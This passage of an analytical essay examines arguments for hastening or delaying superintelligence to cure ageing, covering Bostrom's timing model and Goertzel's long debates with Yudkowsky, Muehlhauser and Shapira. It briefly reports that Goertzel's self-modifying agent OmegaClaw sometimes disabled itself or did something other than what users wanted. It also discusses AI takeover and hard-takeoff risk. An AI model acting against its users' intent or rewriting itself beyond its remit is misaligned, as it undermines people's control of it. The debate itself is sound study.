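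This threshold depends on AI largely defeating ageing. If AI added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. *Requiem for the hopes of a pre-AI world*, posted on LessWrong, objects that most people show little interest in living for centuries, and asks how the calculation changes if significant life extension has no value. In Bostrom's simplest model, no risk would then be acceptable unless AI also made life better.

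Bostrom then lets safety improve over time. The best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. For example, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth every year, the best delay is about eight months. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually under ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow.

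However, the model's death rate is too high for short delays. Bostrom derives it from the 40 years that people have left on average, so 2.5 per cent of them die every year from the start. His own count of 170,000 deaths a day works out to only about 0.8 per cent a year. The current rate is lower because most deaths come late in life. With 0.8 per cent in the formula, the best delay in the example rises from eight months to nearly eleven years. The exact answer would be somewhat lower, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the case for a short wait is still much weaker than the basic model suggests.

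Bostrom's more detailed models include a stage between AGI becoming possible and its full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest then, because researchers can study the actual system, and he often finds a pause of months or a few years worthwhile at that stage. He summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He acknowledges that the old, sick and poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. He also warns that a badly run pause could drive research underground or become permanent.

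In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he was worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65. The label is partly fair, because many of Bostrom's models favour reaching AGI sooner than would otherwise happen, but Bostrom also says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. A note at the top of the paper's forum version adds that the impersonal analysis "might never get done" and that deciding the best timing overall would require considering other important factors. For someone who gives future generations much weight, the paper leaves out the strongest reason to wait.

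### Whether curing ageing requires superintelligence

Bostrom's argument for speed would be much weaker if people could cure ageing without superintelligence. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis doubts they can do so unaided. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) reports that he told a meeting of longevity clinics that the body's chemistry is too complex for any human to understand, and that he looks to AI and robotic experiments instead. Such hopes seem common in the movement. In *Alex P's Shortform*, Alex P reports that people in longevity circles are excited about AI curing ageing and dismiss concerns about safety.

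In *Removing the pressure to rush*, David Wood (2026) argues that present-day AI and laboratory experiments could be enough to treat ageing. He thinks doctors can repair the damage that accumulates with age without understanding everything that causes it. In his view, the main obstacle is a lack of data on how different repairs work together, not a lack of machine intelligence. If he is right, even a superintelligence might have to wait for experiments, although it could probably design better ones and run more of them.

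Wood also argues that visible progress against ageing would make people less willing to gamble on AI. His evidence so far is limited. The foundation he helps to run, which the article asks readers to fund, wants to at least double the remaining lifespan of mice that start treatment at 18 months old. Such mice normally live to about 30 months. Its first project combined four treatments between 2023 and 2025, and their benefits added up but fell short of the target. A second project, with eight treatments, was in its pilot phase in February 2026. Wood expected to reach the target by the end of 2030, though more likely in a later project than in this one. Success in mice would not show that the treatments work in people.

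Bostrom agrees that better medicine could justify a longer wait. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would now. But the effect depends on how much people care about the distant future. In models where death rates fall to those of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, the best pause becomes only modestly longer if people discount future years by 3 per cent annually, but can become much longer at 1.5 per cent, especially when the AI is still very dangerous. Wood's mice might therefore persuade patient people to wait for a safer AI, but have much less effect on people who want its benefits soon.

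## Bruce Klein, Ben Goertzel and the plan to end ageing with AGI

In 2005 Bruce Klein, the founder of the Immortality Institute, began working to promote AGI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had persuaded him that AGI could solve the biological problems preventing much longer lives. The plan would work only if AGI came soon enough, if a lack of intelligence was what held back biological research, and if the AGI stayed benign. Since 2000, Goertzel has argued with Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute about how to keep an AGI benign.

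### From a documentary to a research field

Goertzel told the story some years later to Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute and then MIRI. Klein, a futurist whose "main focus in life was human immortality", came to Maryland to film him for a documentary. They kept talking, and Goertzel convinced Klein that building AGI was a very good way to approach immortality, then asked him to help raise money for his research. Klein struggled to find investors and decided that they should first make AGI better known so that money would be easier to raise.

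The documentary was presumably *Exploring Life Extension*. The finished film contains 80 interviews, according to IEET, and LearnOutLoud lists its length as an hour and three quarters. When Klein filmed the Fight Aging! blogger in May 2005, the blogger thought Klein should use his contacts to fund a prominent life-extension project in the Institute's name, perhaps a research prize. Klein instead sought funding for AGI.

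Goertzel had already begun to promote the field by editing a book of papers by researchers with similar ambitions. His working title was "Real AI" until his friend Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". But Goertzel says that without Klein he would not have thought of running conferences, which he calls "more a Bruce approach than a Ben approach".

Their first AGI workshop took place in North Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006. Klein handled the logistics and Goertzel invited researchers he knew. Attendance was free, and the two covered the costs themselves, mostly with Klein's money. In a lecture two months later, Goertzel (2007) called the workshop probably the first large "collision" between academic AI researchers and radical futurists. Attendees included Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis, Sam Adams of IBM, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis.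 Goertzel found that many of the academics were more interested in superhuman AI than they usually liked to admit. *Seminal Singularity and AGI Events* (2006), a blog post, was less enthusiastic about the workshop and the Singularity Summit held a week earlier. It criticised people for mostly working alone, without a shared vocabulary, and theorists for being reluctant to act.

Goertzel and Wang (2006) published papers from the workshop as *Advances in artificial general intelligence*. According to UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel* page, Goertzel chaired the programme committee for the first full conference, held at the University of Memphis in 2008. The conference became an annual event. Klein later helped start Singularity University, an educational organisation in California. Ray Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis were the famous names behind it, but Goertzel says it would not have happened without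 six months of organising by Klein and his wife at the time, Susan Fonseca.

Most of this comes from Goertzel's recollection, and he is the only source for the conversation in which he won Klein over. Klein's own account is missing, as are any forum posts in which either man presented the plan to the Institute's members. Some evidence from the time supports Klein's role. Goertzel credited him in the 2006 lecture with helping to organise the workshop, and a footnote to the printed version lists Klein as president of Novamente, Goertzel's AI company, and director of a nonprofit AGI research institute.

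### How AGI was supposed to extend life

Goertzel gave the lecture in Vermont and spoke about the role of AGI in "cybernetic immortality". He distinguished living forever in one's own body from living on in a computer, and talked mostly about the second. He admitted that "basically everything" still stood in the way of uploading. Nobody had a detailed enough scan of a brain or a good enough computer to run it on, and nobody understood self-awareness well enough to know whether a copy would preserve what mattered.

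He thought AI scientists could help with the scanning and the hardware. Researchers could also experiment with willing AIs, by moving one to a different computer or doubling its intelligence and then asking whether it still felt like the same mind. If it never felt the same, people would know that doubling their own intelligence would destroy their identity. But an AI's report that it felt the same would be no more conclusive than a human duplicate's claim to be the original.

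His case for curing ageing in the body is much shorter. He told Muehlhauser that AGI would solve the biology, and wrote in 2010 that it would "surely" help to cure diseases and greatly extend life, but he did not explain how in either place.

He also thought AGI was close. In the lecture, as printed in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2007), he said powerful AGI was quite possible by 2020, and that Novamente might achieve it in five years with enough funding and if everything went right. At the time, his team had built about 40 per cent of the system and was teaching it to play fetch in a simulated world. *The New Atlantis* (2009) reported that he told that year's Singularity Summit he had seven years left, because in his 2006 talk he had promised a positive Singularity within ten years if people really tried.

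All these dates passed without AGI. In a 2026 debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, which Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel said that humanity hadn't really tried until ChatGPT appeared. He has a point about funding, but a forecast that depends on people trying hard enough is difficult to prove wrong. He now expects AGI in about 2029. Someone who was 60 at the time of the Bethesda workshop would be 83 by then, rather than 74 under the earlier forecast, and the AGI would still have to find a cure for ageing.

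Biological research may also need other things more than intelligence. In the post about Klein's visit, Fight Aging! described the science of longer life as "just" a matter of "details, money and work", and blamed slow progress on a lack of public support. If that was right, Klein might have done more good by raising money for ageing research directly. An AGI could take over much of the detailed work, but if Wood is right that the main obstacle is a lack of data, it would still have to wait for experiments. Researchers need decades to learn whether a treatment adds decades to people's lives, unless they can predict its long-term effects from early signs.

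### The argument with Yudkowsky, from 2000 to 2003

In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, where Goertzel was trying to build AGI. Goertzel recalls in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025) that Yudkowsky wanted the company to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself.

In an email from that October, *'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) described a more specific disagreement. He wrote that Goertzel expected a Friendly AI to become more intelligent slowly, while still working within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that the change would be very fast, or at least that it made sense to design for a fast one.

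By May 2003, Goertzel had moved some way towards Yudkowsky's position. That month, he divided the SL4 debate by how fast people expected takeoff to be. Hibbard quotes him as expecting a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring. He thought a soft takeoff allowed obvious safeguards, such as government regulation and careful peer review, that a hard one did not.

Hibbard had started that exchange two weeks earlier by criticizing the Singularity Institute for ignoring politics. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers worth billions of dollars. He thought the corporations and governments that owned these computers would give the AIs values that served profit or power. He concluded that only public pressure for regulation, with an agency to enforce it, could make the owners protect everyone's interests.

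Yudkowsky answered the next day, in a message that Hibbard reproduces on his website. He was more worried about accidents than about selfish owners. He thought anyone who wanted an AI to serve a narrow interest would understand too little about AI to make it do even that, so people who fought over its values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He also doubted that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. He could not write safety rules himself, because they would protect a project only if its researchers already understood enough to write them.

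Hibbard replied that designers would have to convince the regulators, as they do with other dangerous technologies. Outlaw projects would be at a disadvantage because they would have to hide their computers and staff. He did not want regulation to begin until machines showed real intelligence, which he thought was decades away. He found it "disturbing" that some countries might not regulate AI at all, and could only hope that the world would be more cooperative by then.

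Yudkowsky was probably right that officials could not make a careless project safe. But a regulator can refuse permission to someone who can't show that their AI is safe, even without knowing how to build a safe one. Such regulation could gain time, provided that takeoff was slow enough for officials to act and that they could find anyone developing AI without permission.

### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel went on to work with the Singularity Institute, where for a time he held the title of director of research. In 2008 the Institute and Novamente jointly paid to start OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. But by 2010, people influenced by the Institute were telling him in blog comments that they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they thought its success would kill everyone.

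He replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an essay that IEET also carries. By the "Scary Idea" he meant the claim that advanced AGI is highly likely to wipe out humanity unless its builders start from a design they can prove safe, or something close to it. He agreed that AGI might cause extinction, but not that it probably would. Since he could find no clear statement of the argument, he reconstructed it himself:

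| Premise | Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about people. | This is plausible, but great intelligence may bring empathy with it. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose respect for them. | Human values have changed throughout history and are fairly robust. |
| Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely and people could do little to stop it. | It is possible, but very unlikely before an AGI clearly matches a highly intelligent person, and progress to that level will be fairly gradual. |
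| A hard takeoff would very probably end in disaster unless the AGI had a provably Friendly design. | Nobody knows the probability yet, and experiments with early AGIs will help to identify what it depends on. |

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. A proof would depend on current physics, which might change, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody had. He proposed building simple AGIs first, such as "artificial toddlers" and robot butlers, and studying how they behaved. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He was much more worried about people misusing early AGIs than about a hard takeoff.

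One commenter had compared building an AGI without being certain of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel answered that people who avoid creating "beneficial AGI" because of speculative worries are "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases and extend life. Klein supported AGI for the same reason, but Goertzel used it to accuse those who held back. His argument assumes that the AGI will be beneficial, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

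Muehlhauser discussed the essay with Goertzel in a written exchange, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Both men thought that involuntary death was bad and that the right technology could prevent it. Goertzel complained that whenever he asked the Institute's people to justify the Scary Idea, they told him that a random mind would not be friendly, and that if he persisted, they fell back on saying that the risk was not zero. He said that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, and bring it up with care.

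Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute had never published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through it. His concession does little to show that building AGI is safe. A disaster can be far from certain and still have a 10 or 30 per cent chance of happening, which ought to worry anyone who hopes to live for centuries.

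They also discussed whether a very intelligent machine could have a pointless goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called the goal "stupid" and suspected that a real mind would drift away from it. Muehlhauser thought it was stupid only by human standards. Citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, he said a machine with that goal was unlikely to change it. The usual reason is that a machine is less likely to achieve a goal if it stops pursuing it.

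Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for drift. Even if he was right about it, an AGI that could drift away from making Mickey Mouses could also drift away from looking after people, so he still needed a reason to think that it would drift towards kindness.

One reader suggested that people on LessWrong pictured an AGI as a formal program, while Goertzel pictured something half program and half person. That would help explain why he found it natural to talk about raising an AGI, and why they were unconvinced.

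### Goertzel's position in 2025 and 2026

Responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Goertzel again accepted that nobody could rule out extinction but denied that it was likely. He objected to treating intelligence as pure optimisation, because he thinks intelligence and values develop together. He argued that mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and that people extend their compassion more widely than other mammals do. He added that developers can already influence the behaviour of large language models through training.

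Animals are weak evidence about machines. Mammals look after their young, so evolution favoured affection in them. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that a mind that did not evolve would inherit no sympathy. Language models are better evidence, but good behaviour in today's systems does not show that a much more powerful one would keep the values its developers wanted.

A reader also pointed out that Goertzel had misstated the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that disaster will follow if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current technology, not that beneficial AGI is impossible. Goertzel could reply that his own design, Hyperon, is very different from a language model, but he told Shapira that language models could be a valuable part of an AGI, and his latest experimental agent uses one.

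In their debate, Shapira raised the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. Goertzel called it "dishonest and misleading", although he thought it probably true in principle. He thinks the important question is which combinations people are likely to build. He had tried and failed to convince himself that a superintelligence with bad values would eventually become compassionate. He therefore thinks a good outcome depends on who builds the first AGI and why, and he fears that they will be more interested in wealth and power than in the good of humanity.

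Goertzel's remedy is to have many people own and run AGI, so that no company or government controls it. Shapira could not see how power would stay balanced among so many superhuman systems. Goertzel expected the systems to share their thoughts and cooperate, because cooperation solves more problems than conflict. But AIs could cooperate well with each other while ignoring people, so decentralisation helps only if enough of them care about people to begin with. Goertzel accepted that a network of AIs might be malevolent.

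Shapira thought it would be hard to make an AI care. Goertzel compared it to raising children, and said his three adult children had turned out to be "pretty nice people". Shapira replied that it was hard to tell how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that children have a built-in capacity for compassion, and that an AGI would need the right design as well as a good upbringing. Yudkowsky had been looking for that design since *Creating Friendly AI*, so the comparison with parenting leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved.

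Goertzel's team has begun to see small failures in OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that can rewrite its own code. The agent has sometimes disabled itself, or misunderstood what a user wanted and done something else. The team now has it test changes on a copy of itself first. Goertzel also believes he has a mathematical argument that a beneficial superintelligence would probably keep its goals as it modified itself, partly because it could simulate the effects of a change in advance. He has no such proof for an AGI that has just reached human level. Yet he considers the period between human-level AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous, because rival leaders may try to use AGIs against each other. As Shapira observed, an early AGI might settle on goals that are horrible for people before it becomes stable.

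That period may be short. Goertzel now expects a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months of human-level AGI, so slow takeoff can no longer explain his optimism. That pace would also leave little time for people to study early AGIs and then decide together what to do, as he proposed in his 2010 essay. He told Shapira that a benevolent, democratic world government capable of managing AGI was pleasant to imagine but unlikely in the next few years.

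Even so, Goertzel would rather go faster, because he fears that humanity may destroy itself without AGI, for example in a nuclear war. Asked for the probability of doom, he joked that it was pi per cent, since he thought nobody could estimate it rationally. But anyone who chooses to speed up AGI is relying on at least a rough estimate of the danger. Shapira then asked whether he would turn a dial that doubled the speed of everyone's AI research. Goertzel said he would, because he expected his own group to reach AGI first. But if his group is ahead, it would also get there first at the present speed. Turning the dial might bring a cure in time for some people now close to death, but it would also halve the time left to learn how to keep an early AGI's goals stable.
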